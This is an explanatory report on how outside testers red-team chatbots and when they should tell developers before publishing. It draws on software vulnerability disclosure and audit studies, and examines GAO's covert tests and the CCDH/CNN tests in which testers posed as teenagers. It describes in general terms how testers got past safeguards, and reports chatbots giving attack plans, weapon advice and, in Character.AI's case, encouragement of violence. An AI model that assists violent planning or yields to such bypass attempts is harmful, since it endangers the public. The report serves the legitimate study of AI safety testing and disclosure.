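# Outside red-teaming of chatbots and whether to tell developers before publishing

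## How outside testers work, and the disclosure customs they inherited

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm, as an adversary or a careless user might. The company that develops a chatbot usually red-teams it before release and may pay contractors to do more. Outside testers do similar work without a job or contract from the developer. They include academics, security firms, newsrooms, advocacy groups and government auditors, and most test a chatbot after its release, in the form the public uses. A tester who finds dangerous answers has to decide whether to tell the developer, when, and in how much detail.

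Researchers have only begun to write rules for these choices. For now, outside testers borrow from two older practices: reporting security holes in software, and covertly testing landlords, employers and businesses for discrimination or other misconduct.

### Testers and their access

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sort evaluations by how independent the evaluator is of the developer. First-party evaluators work inside the company, second-party evaluators work for it under contract, and third-party evaluators have no contractual relationship with it. There are grey areas all along this scale, and outside testers belong at the third-party end.

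Much of outside testers' work involves no trickery. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 leading chatbots on 10 provably false claims and found that the chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. Forum AI, an evaluation company, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news; nearly 36% of the answers to election questions contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Two academics compared companies' promises with their products by reading websites and technical documents and then talking to the chatbots, as George Washington University described in *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025). Other testers play a role; CNN and the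 Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, simulated teenage users to test 10 chatbots, Hart reported for The Verge.

All of these people can work from an ordinary account, free or paid. They see what the public gets, including any filters and age settings the developer has added, but typing questions by hand is slow. A test persona, which is an ordinary account set up for an invented user, lets the tester see how the chatbot responds to a thirteen-year-old or a person in distress. Security firms and university laboratories more often pay for the developer's programming interface (API), which lets a script send thousands of prompts and store every reply. But the model behind an API may lack safeguards that the developer builds into its consumer app, so a failure found in one may not occur in the other.

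Developers care more than testers tend to expect about which system was tested and how. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations for *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting form. The developers among them said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and even the tester's location, since local law can matter. Most of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed have a field for the model's name but leave the other details to free text or omit them.

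None of these forms of access includes the training data or the developer's logs. An outside tester can therefore show that a chatbot gives a bad answer, but can rarely show why or how many real users have received the same answer.

### When to tell the developer, and how much to reveal

An outside tester can tell the developer before the test, tell it after the test but before publication, or let it find out from the publication. Public arguments about outside testing tend to confuse these three choices. A covert test is run without the developer's knowledge, but the tester may still give the developer months of warning before publishing. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their developers, as FedScoop reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Yet the four companies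 submitted written responses to the findings, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

Testers can warn a developer before publication in two ways. Notification means telling the developer about a finding in enough detail to reproduce the problem and fix it. The right of reply, a custom of journalists and auditors, means showing the subject the findings for comment shortly before publication. A company that receives a summary on Tuesday for an article on Thursday has had its right of reply, but its engineers may have too little detail to reproduce the problem and no time to fix it. In a published report, "contacted the developer" could mean either.

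In coordinated disclosure, the tester notifies the developer, waits for a period agreed or fixed in advance (the embargo), and then publishes. In full disclosure, the tester publishes every detail at once, with little or no notice to the developer.

Testers must also choose how much to reveal. They can report only that a flaw exists, include the chatbot's answer, or also explain how they got it by giving the prompts, their order and the settings. They can tell different audiences different amounts, for example by sending the developer everything and publishing only a description.

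In software security the middle level seldom causes trouble, because a compromised program's output is rarely dangerous to read, but a chatbot's answer can be dangerous on its own. GAO withheld both its prompts and the specific attack "recipes" that the chatbots had supplied, FedScoop reported. Sexual images of children, real or synthetic, are even harder to handle. Even possessing them or submitting them as evidence may be illegal, as Longpre and colleagues point out, so a tester who comes across such a failure may have no lawful way to send the output to the developer.

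The terms for findings also come partly from software. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a vulnerability, roughly, as a defect in software or hardware that lets an attacker do things the system would not normally allow. Longpre and colleagues use the broader term "flaw" for any conditions or behaviors of an AI system that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not an attacker is involved. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and sometimes on several developers' models.

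### Deadlines in software security

CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities since it was founded in 1988. A coordinator is a third party that receives a report, alerts every developer (or "vendor", in security terms) with an affected product, and manages the timing of publication.

*The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, includes corrections from practitioners. From memory, they say that people who found vulnerabilities had long traded them in secret, and that Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, grew out of dissatisfaction with how CERT handled reports. One of them also points to a December 1994 debate in which full disclosure was clearly not yet the norm.

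Supporters of full disclosure argue that customers deserve to know about defects in what they have bought, and that informed customers will demand repairs and choose better next time. CERT/CC says this approach typically gives the vendor less than a day's warning, if any. At the other extreme, nobody publishes anything, sometimes because a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids it. Under limited disclosure, which lies between the two, the finder announces the problem but withholds the technical details, especially the "proof of concept" (a working example of the attack), hoping that a fix arrives before attackers work out the rest.

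One compromise was to tell the vendor first and publish later. Its supporters at first called this "responsible disclosure". Christey and Wysopal, who drafted a proposed internet standard for it, tried to give "responsible" a neutral meaning by tying it to a formal, repeatable process for reporting, evaluating, resolving and publishing vulnerabilities. But the word still implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. CERT/CC now prefers "coordinated" because it considers "responsible" vague and thinks it turns attention to who is good and who is bad.

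The compromise had no deadline. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. According to Government Technology, it would still not publish exploits, the code that shows how to use a vulnerability.

CERT/CC's 45-day rule remains in force, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains the reasoning behind it. The center considers 45 days already hard for a large organization to meet, but it has found that when no qualified body will publish, frustrated finders often feel they have no choice but to go public themselves to pressure the vendor into acting. It shortens the period when there is evidence of active exploitation and lengthens it when a fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It makes a good-faith effort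 to tell vendors its plans before publishing, and it effectively gives them a right of reply by posting their statements even when they dispute its assessment.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in products from Google and other companies, adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors set the date of publication. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same vulnerabilities, so delays could leave users exposed. It now gives a vendor 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix within that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes on day 90, though it may grant a 14-day extension if the vendor commits to releasing a fix within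 that time. For vulnerabilities that attackers already use, the deadline is seven days.

Project Zero's own figures cover 1,927 vulnerabilities from February 2015, when it introduced the extension, to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the extra fortnight, and Project Zero disclosed the remaining 60 without a patch. Vendors can therefore meet the deadline, but it is less clear from these figures how many would have moved as fast without one, although the team reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

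Some confusion in the debate comes from differing uses of the word "coordinated". Project Zero uses it for the older practice in which the vendor chooses the disclosure date, and presents its own deadline as an alternative. CERT/CC counts a scheme as coordinated even if the finder may publish at the end of the proposed period against the vendor's wishes. Writing about AI more often follows CERT/CC's usage, which makes Project Zero's 90-day deadline a form of coordinated disclosure.

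In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing vulnerabilities before publishing their details. Willis (2025) said that within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team would publish only the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days expire. The team had argued earlier that such a notice gives attackers nothing useful, since all complex software has vulnerabilities. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed new reports to Apple from the week before.

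Governments and standards bodies have since taken up the practice. US federal civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*). The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 gives vendors requirements and advice on receiving reports and publishing remedies.

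### Audit studies and undercover reporting

The other tradition starts from the opposite assumption about warning. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination by landlords. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. In a correspondence test, the researcher writes two equivalent résumés, puts a name such as Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, and sends them to real employers at random. A difference in the replies is evidence of discrimination. In an in-person audit, hired testers apply for a job or a mortgage, or go to buy a car.

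An employer who knew of the test would behave well while it lasted, so the test has to be secret. This secrecy breaks the research ethics rule of informed consent, and many published studies do not mention telling the subjects afterwards. Sandvig and colleagues explain that scholars accept this because the evidence matters enough to society to outweigh the deception and the wasted time. The exemption has limits. In 2001 a Columbia University business professor sent made-up complaints of food poisoning to New York restaurants to study their customer service. The restaurateurs sued, and his dean called the study an egregious error of judgment.

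Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method to study internet platforms, with programs or paid volunteers in place of the job applicants. They recognized that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, with little interest in any single landlord, while an audit of a search engine would inevitably focus on Google. They therefore expected platform audits to resemble investigative reporting and powerful companies to resist them.

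Journalists have their own disclosure customs. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) tells reporters to avoid undercover methods unless open ones will not yield information vital to the public, and to seek out the subjects of their coverage diligently so that they can respond to allegations of wrongdoing. It does not require reporters to delay publication until the subject fixes the problem. For example, a landlord who discriminates does not need 90 days to stop, and holding the story until he stopped would let him escape public accountability for what he had done.

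### Where chatbots fit neither custom

Security researchers look for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, which is how the main catalogue of software vulnerabilities defines a vulnerability. But many of a chatbot's worst answers, such as the wrong answers about elections, come in response to plain questions. Cattell and colleagues propose to include these by defining a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope. Their definition depends heavily on what the developer has chosen to state, so they also ask developers to publish fuller accounts of what each model is for and propose an independent panel to settle disputes. Longpre and colleagues also count breaches of implicit policies, which lets testers report more kinds of flaws but gives developers more grounds to dispute the reports.

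The same prompt can also produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. A single bad reply from a chatbot might therefore be a rare slip or its usual behavior, whereas a classic software bug such as a buffer overflow either works or does not. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some emails, so a report of one miss is not very informative, but a reliable way to get past the filter is worth knowing. At the other end of their scale, they place outputs that a developer cannot tolerate even once. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports state how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output. Without that figure, a tester can make a sound product look terrible, and a developer can dismiss a real problem as a fluke on statistical grounds that no outsider can check.

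Social scientists who run audits are used to counting, and in that respect their tradition suits chatbots better, but the systems they audit keep changing. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the content that algorithms select as dynamic and short-lived, and a chatbot that the developer updates without notice is no more stable. When a reporter asks for comment, the company may say it cannot reproduce the result, and both may be telling the truth about different versions.

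Setting a deadline assumes that a fix will exist by a particular day. To correct a model, a developer may have to retrain it, change its architecture, or redefine what it is for, and the bad answer may become rarer without disappearing. Users of a hosted chatbot cannot see which version they have, Cattell and colleagues note, and nobody can reproduce the original problem after a repair. A hosted chatbot is easier to update than software in one way, because the developer changes it for everyone at once, so Project Zero's extra 30 days for users to install a patch would be unnecessary. If people have downloaded a model and run it themselves, the developer's fix does not change their old copies.

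A method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on others', and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors, so the finder has to notify each one. The two software institutions differ on how widely to share such reports. CERT/CC gives advance information to anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose products are not vulnerable. Google Project Zero by default declines to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen leaks and slower patches when information spread under embargo. Telling more developers about a universal jailbreak gives more of them a chance to fix it but also makes a leak more likely.

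Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly, and it replies with a starvation diet. Any teenager could type the same question, so publishing the exchange gives an attacker nothing, while an embargo delays warning parents. A tester might fairly ask the company for comment and publish within days, provided the tester had repeated the question enough times to know that the answer was not a fluke. Now suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets several companies' models to answer requests about weapons. Revealing that the jailbreak exists carries little risk, but anyone who can copy text could use the prompt itself. Project Zero can say that an attacker would need to do substantial further work to use most of its proofs of concept, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak usually can't say the same about the prompt.

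## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO tested four chatbots with prompts that anyone who obtained them could have used to try to repeat the tests. GAO normally audits federal agencies, but Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security and the economy. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO's 61-page report, *Artificial Intelligence*, is dated October 16 and was released to the public on November 18.

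### Design and results

GAO used survey and web-traffic data to identify the most used chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (SpaceXAI). Its investigators tested the consumer versions available that spring. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists these as the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.

After talking with experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing that would kill or injure many people, and an attack on the electrical grid that would damage the economy. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and tested each chatbot once. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), citing the agency's summary, reported that GAO randomly assigned each chatbot a letter from A to D and presented the results under those letters.

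Cybernews, which interviewed Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, reports in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the investigators posed as ordinary users. In every test they triggered safeguards, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension. They got past these with techniques that GAO calls common, and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

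GAO checked whether the information was viable by doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. A bomb squad commander, for example, reviewed one set of instructions and told investigators it would work. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that GAO modified some checks for safety and left some instructions untested. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", meaning that the information could help someone plan an attack, but it did not try to establish that an attack would succeed.

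The investigators also found that some maps were wrong, some responses overlooked physical barriers, and one plan gave a date that did not match a scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two chatbots in the bombing scenario produced no hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). But only those two gave exact dates, according to Bot Mutiny's account of GAO's results, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. Walsh may have been speaking only of the technical instructions.

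### What GAO told the companies

GAO gave the companies no notice before the tests, which is its long-standing practice. GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007), testimony to Congress, describes "red team" operations in which its investigators tested federal agencies without warning them. After each operation, the team held a "corrective action briefing", where it told officials they had been covertly tested, shared the results and, if necessary, suggested remedies (GAO, 2007).

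Secrecy is useful in testing chatbots because a company that knew which accounts belonged to GAO could watch them more closely or treat them differently. It also let the investigators see how the companies responded to suspicious conversations. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended, IBTimes UK reported. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error.

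The choice of account may have affected the results too. FedScoop reported that SpaceXAI told GAO it moderates accounts differently depending on risk, and that the paid US accounts in the tests were lower risk than free or foreign ones. The investigators might therefore have had a harder time with a free account. But an attacker in the United States could pay for a subscription as easily as GAO did.

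All four companies learned of the findings before the public. GAO interviewed officials from each company and printed their written comments in the report. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* dates the letters from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to October. Since GAO dated the report October 16, those three companies presumably knew the main findings by the first half of that month, at least a month before the release. Scripps News gives no date for SpaceXAI's comment. It is unclear from these accounts when GAO first approached each company. The delay between a test and the first warning could have been a few weeks or almost half a year, and during that time the public was using chatbots with weaknesses that GAO had found but the developers perhaps did not know about.

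The companies also seem to have had different amounts of detail. OpenAI said it had rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, so it must have had the requests themselves, either from GAO or from its own logs. Walsh has described discussing more than 300 prompts with one company. FedScoop does not name the company, but the number is consistent with OpenAI's 325.

Anthropic had less information and, by its own account, not enough to reproduce the results when it wrote to GAO in October. In that letter, it thanked GAO's staff for their care with sensitive material and asked for "any additional detail GAO can share" so that it could do so and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News. It also told GAO that it could not verify the findings, CBS News reported. It is unclear how much detail Google and SpaceXAI had. Their quoted comments are about later improvements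 and, in SpaceXAI's case, the type of account. Both companies could have made these comments without seeing any of the prompts.

In the terms used for software, OpenAI had something close to notification, while Anthropic had a right of reply. GAO had good reason to be careful about sending attack instructions to four companies, but it could have given each company the names of the test accounts and the dates of the conversations. The developer of a hosted chatbot can usually look up the rest in its own records, if it has not deleted them, so nobody has to send the dangerous text.

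### The companies' objections

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester who misrepresents the purpose of a request can get harmful content from an AI system, but it objected to drawing wider conclusions from so few tests. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, that its results applied only to the time of the tests, and that they could not be used to compare the chatbots.

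One trial can establish little about frequency. Let *p* be the probability that a team with GAO's skills gets usable information from a particular chatbot in 12 hours. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only values of *p* below 5%. If *p* were the same for all four chatbots, the probability of four successes would be *p*⁴, and four successes would rule out values below about 47%. But nobody has shown that the four chatbots are equally weak, or that the two scenarios are equally hard.

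Random assignment does little to balance differences between products across the scenarios when each scenario has only two chatbots. It would do so in a large experiment, but here it mainly protects GAO from the suspicion that it gave a particular company the easier task.

A single success is enough, however, to show that a chatbot can fail. GAO succeeded with each of the four most used chatbots, and all four companies had presumably tried to prevent this kind of failure. The tests support the claim that skilled and persistent people could get such information from the versions on sale that spring, but they do not measure how often less skilled people would fail.

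The companies and GAO also disagreed about what to count. The company that discussed more than 300 prompts with GAO said a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third redirected the user to something less harmful, which would mean almost none were harmful. OpenAI's review found three responses that fell short of its policies, which would be less than 1% if all three were among the 325.

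Walsh replied that GAO had still obtained the information it was after. Both positions can be true. If each of 300 prompts had an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one would be about 95%. Real prompts in a conversation are not independent, but the example shows why a low failure rate per answer gives little protection against someone who can keep asking. An attacker may also be able to combine answers that are harmless individually, and a company that grades each answer separately would not count those as failures.

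Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured "uplift", meaning how much a chatbot adds to what a person could do without it, for example with a web search. GAO accepts that many of the specifics are available online. It argues that the chatbots helped produce plans in hours that could otherwise have taken weeks or months, and that they could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

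GAO did not test the claim about speed, which is probably the most alarming one in the report. IBTimes UK reported that GAO, responding to Anthropic, acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of the investigation. Such a comparison would give two groups of people the same task, one with a chatbot and the other with only a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Without that comparison, "weeks or months" remains GAO's estimate of how long the work would have taken.

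OpenAI raised a related problem, saying that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed OpenAI to further information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

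That answer is enough to support GAO's narrower finding that the safeguards failed, but it supports the 12-hour figure less well. A professional investigator knows which questions to ask and can recognize a useless answer, while a novice with the same chatbot might spend the 12 hours on a plan that could never work. An outsider would need to read the conversations to judge how much the investigators' knowledge mattered.

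All four companies said that they had improved their products since the tests. Google noted that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI said that it had improved every layer of its technology, including training, moderation and the model's tendency to refuse requests with hidden criminal intent. An OpenAI spokesperson made the same point to ABC News, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026).

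They are right that the results describe older versions, but that will be true of almost any audit that takes ten months. If that were reason enough to dismiss a finding, companies could dismiss almost any audit of this length. It is more useful to ask whether the new versions resist the same kind of attempt, and of the four companies, only OpenAI is reported to have tested this. When it reran the requests, its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and it refused the prompts behind the three responses that had fallen short. GAO's report contains no independent check of these results.

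The rerun was also an easy test for the new model, because GAO's investigators had written those requests for an older version of ChatGPT and had kept trying after it refused. An attacker facing GPT-6 Astra would adjust to its refusals too. A new attempt of up to 12 hours by people with the same skills would be better evidence.

### What GAO kept from the public

Walsh told Cybernews that GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work, and that staying quiet would have meant ignoring the problem. GAO also had a duty to the senator who had asked for the investigation. Telling only the companies might have led to the same fixes, but it would have left Congress without evidence for decisions about regulation. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised that one of its first hearings in the new Congress will be on AI risks, and has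 said she will look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. GAO made no recommendations because the report reviews private products, not a federal agency's work.

The published report names the four chatbots, describes the two scenarios and discusses in general terms techniques for getting past safeguards. GAO left out the prompts because publishing them could help others reproduce the experiments. This was a sound decision, because someone with bad intentions could have used the prompts on the same chatbots the same day. GAO had no assurance that the companies had fixed anything, especially since one of them was still asking for the details it needed.

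Without the prompts, independent researchers cannot check the work. They can't rerun the prompts to see how often they succeed, or try them on newer models to test the companies' claims of improvement. They also can't settle OpenAI's complaint by reading what the investigators typed. Experts confirmed that the plans were viable, but they assessed the information that came out of the tests, not how reliably the chatbots produced it.

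GAO could recover some of this without publishing the prompts. It could share the full conversations in confidence with a few outside specialists and let them publish only whether they had reproduced the results, how often, and on which versions. This would increase the risk of a leak because more people would have the prompts. But GAO describes the techniques as common, and an attacker without these prompts can already try others.

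GAO hid which chatbot produced which result for the same reason, that names could allow others to repeat the experiments, according to Rediff's *US Report Flags ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Over Terror Attack Risks* (2026). That reason is harder to defend here. GAO had already announced that all four chatbots had failed, and without the prompts, an attacker who learned Platform A's name would know little more than which product to try first for a particular purpose.

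GAO sometimes does give names in such cases. Another of its reports with the same date describes a covert test in which auditors, posing as a fictitious requester, sent the armed forces 26 requests for service members' records. The services processed 18 of them and improperly released personal information in one case, and GAO named the Army as the service responsible, according to Glenn (2026), in *GAO covertly tested 26 requests for service members’ records from the Pentagon*. GAO named the Army even though it called the test "nongeneralizable", meaning the result describes those requests and not the department's overall error rate. Knowing that the Army had accepted a request with missing details might help an impostor, but the possible harm is much smaller than in the chatbot tests.

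A better argument for anonymity is that readers would have treated the named results as a ranking. The chatbots might have faced different scenarios, and each had only one test. But if a newspaper had printed a table showing that one company's chatbot gave an exact date and another's gave none, readers would have concluded that the second was safer. Withholding the names deprived parents and employers of very little, because GAO's tests could not have shown which of the four chatbots was safest.

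Because GAO kept the companies anonymous, users cannot tell which one suspended the investigator's account or which two removed material from the chat histories. Customers might reasonably want to know this, and these facts do not depend on sample size. If a company says it has strengthened its safeguards, readers also cannot compare that reply with what its own chatbot did. GAO could have named the companies behind the suspension and removals while keeping the attack results anonymous, unless those details would have revealed which platform was which. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, whose testers posed as teenagers, named the products in their results.

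## Posing as teenagers: the tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN

On March 11, 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Killer Apps*, a report on how ten popular chatbots responded to testers posing as teenagers who appeared to be planning violent attacks. CCDH, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, ran the tests with CNN, and both organizations named the chatbots.

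### Earlier tests with invented children

Researchers posed as children online before they tried it on chatbots. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, commissioned a pilot in which researchers set up "avatar" accounts on several online platforms, modeled them on real children's behavior and interests, and recorded what the platforms showed them. Revealing Reality (2023), the firm that ran the pilot, wanted to know whether the method could show what children under 13 were likely to see. Researchers can learn a lot on social media by watching what an avatar account is shown, but a chatbot tester has to write something first, so the tester's choice of words has much more influence on the result.

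CCDH first used the method on a single chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2025, with accounts set up for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. Kaun (2026), CCDH's head of public affairs, described two hours of structured conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o model, based on a list of 20 questions. ChatGPT gave harmful advice on self-harm and alcohol within two minutes, and on dieting after 20 minutes. PBS reported that it also frequently shared helpful information, such as a crisis hotline. It refused some requests until the researchers gave an innocent reason for asking.

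The Center for Countering Digital Hate published the results in *Fake Friend* in August 2025. Its appendices contain the methodology and the prompts, so OpenAI or anyone else could try to repeat the tests. PBS included a response in which OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to encourage people with thoughts of self-harm to seek help from professionals or people they trust. It is unclear from that response how long before publication OpenAI had seen the findings, or whether it had the conversations themselves.

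### Ten chatbots and 720 responses

For *Killer Apps*, the testers posed as Daniel in the United States and Liam in Ireland, both 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They ran the tests in November and December 2025, using 18 scenarios, nine in each country. The scenarios included school shootings, stabbings, political assassinations, the murder of a healthcare executive, and bombings with political or religious motives, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*.

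Each conversation had four questions. The first suggested that the boy was troubled. In the second he asked about past acts of violence, and in the last two he asked for specific information about a target and about weapons. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the prompts also contained clues such as racist or antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels (an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships). The conversation as a whole therefore contained several warning signs by the time the boy asked about a weapon.

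The testers ran each combination twice and collected 720 responses, according to Gizmodo, which called this "not exactly a huge experiment". That total is consistent with testing ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, with two requests for help in each and two runs of every request. Each chatbot would then have 72 scored responses from 36 different requests.

Voronoi explained that researchers put each response into one of three categories. "Assisted" meant the chatbot provided information that could help someone carry out an attack, "refused" meant it declined, and "not actionable" meant it answered without giving anything useful. They separately recorded whether the chatbot discouraged the user. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* defines discouragement as recognizing violent intent and warning the user about safety, morality or the law.

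Some chatbots began to answer, then deleted the text and refused. The testers often took a screenshot or wrote the answer down first, and they counted it as assistance if it contained usable information. Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian version of CNN's article, describes this rule. It is reasonable because a teenager could take a screenshot too, but a company might fairly reply that its second safeguard had worked, though slightly late. Readers would need to know how many responses were deleted to judge how much the rule affected each score.

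The tests cannot show whether chatbots treat teenagers differently from adults. To measure the effect of age, CCDH and CNN would have needed an adult persona to ask the same questions, just as a résumé audit sends out the same résumé under different names. The companies' age rules also complicate the comparison. The testers set Daniel's age to 13 on Gemini, but Replika told CNN that its app is only for adults, and it is unclear what age the testers gave there.

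### Eight in ten chatbots, three-quarters of responses

The best-known result of *Killer Apps* is that eight in ten chatbots were typically willing to help. CCDH counted a chatbot as typically willing if it assisted in more than half of its responses, whether that was 51% or all of them. If eight chatbots had each helped in 51% of responses and the other two had never helped, the result would still be "8 in 10", but only 41% of all responses would have been harmful.

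The actual share of responses was much higher than that. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, which takes its title from the end of DeepSeek's advice on choosing a rifle, reports that on average the chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, so the other nine chatbots averaged only about 5%.

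The results varied greatly by product. The table combines the published rates with what each company told CNN, as Antena 3 reported it. The ChatGPT figure comes from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*.

| Chatbot | Responses that assisted | Company's reply to CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | Called itself consistently the safest leading AI platform; disputed the method |
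| Meta AI | 97% | Had taken steps to fix the problem |
| ChatGPT | 61% | Had introduced a new model |
| Gemini | More than half | Had introduced a new model |
| Copilot | More than half | Had improved responses with new safety measures |
| DeepSeek | More than half | Did not answer repeated requests |
| Character.AI | More than half | Pointed to notices that its characters and conversations are fictional |
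| Replika | More than half | Was reviewing the findings; said the app is for adults only |
| Snapchat's My AI | At most 46% (refused 54%) | Constantly evaluates and updates its safety measures |
| Claude | 31% (refused 68%) | Constantly evaluates and updates its safety measures |

With 72 responses per chatbot, only the large differences are convincing. If the responses were independent, the 95% range would be about 50% to 72% for ChatGPT's 61%, and about 21% to 42% for Claude's 31%. The true ranges are probably wider, because answers to the same request tend to be alike. Claude clearly did better on these prompts than Perplexity, which never refused. It is less certain that ChatGPT would again be above 50% in a new set of tests, or that My AI would again refuse more than half the time.

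CCDH and CNN asked every product the same questions many times, so they had better grounds than GAO for naming the products. Parents could also use the names to decide which apps to allow, though a ranking from late 2025 soon goes out of date.

Chatbots sometimes helped even after recognizing the danger. Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" before giving detailed advice on rifles, according to Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces CCDH's main findings. CNN found that in many tests, chatbots expressed concern and recommended mental health support, then gave the location of a school or a politician's office in the same short conversation.

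Character.AI, which lets users talk to role-playing characters, was the only product that explicitly encouraged violence. It did so in seven cases and also helped with planning in six of them. The company has since gone bankrupt, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

### What the companies received, and when

CNN sent all ten companies the complete results, including the questions and the chatbots' answers, Antena 3 reported. This is more than Anthropic received from GAO. With the exact questions, a company's engineers could rerun the conversations the same day. If they also knew which accounts the testers had used, they could look for the original conversations in the company's logs.

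CNN's message therefore contained enough information to count as notification. It is less clear whether the companies had time to fix anything, because Antena 3 gives no date for the message or deadline for replies, and does not mention any separate contact by CCDH. Publication came at least ten weeks after the tests ended and possibly more than four months after the first conversations. The companies could have had the results for most of that time or for only a few days.

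The replies contain some clues about how much notice the companies had. CNN asked DeepSeek for comment repeatedly, so it probably did not send just one message the night before publishing. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem identified, which suggests it had at least enough time to look at the results and change something. But Google, OpenAI and Microsoft could have been describing updates they had planned anyway. A new model released in January would count as an improvement "since the tests" even if the company first heard of the tests in March.

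The interval matters because a real teenager could have had the same conversations during those weeks. Once testing ended in December, telling the companies could no longer affect the results. CCDH and CNN could have sent them the transcripts in January and still published in March, which would have given the companies about as long as Project Zero gives a software vendor.

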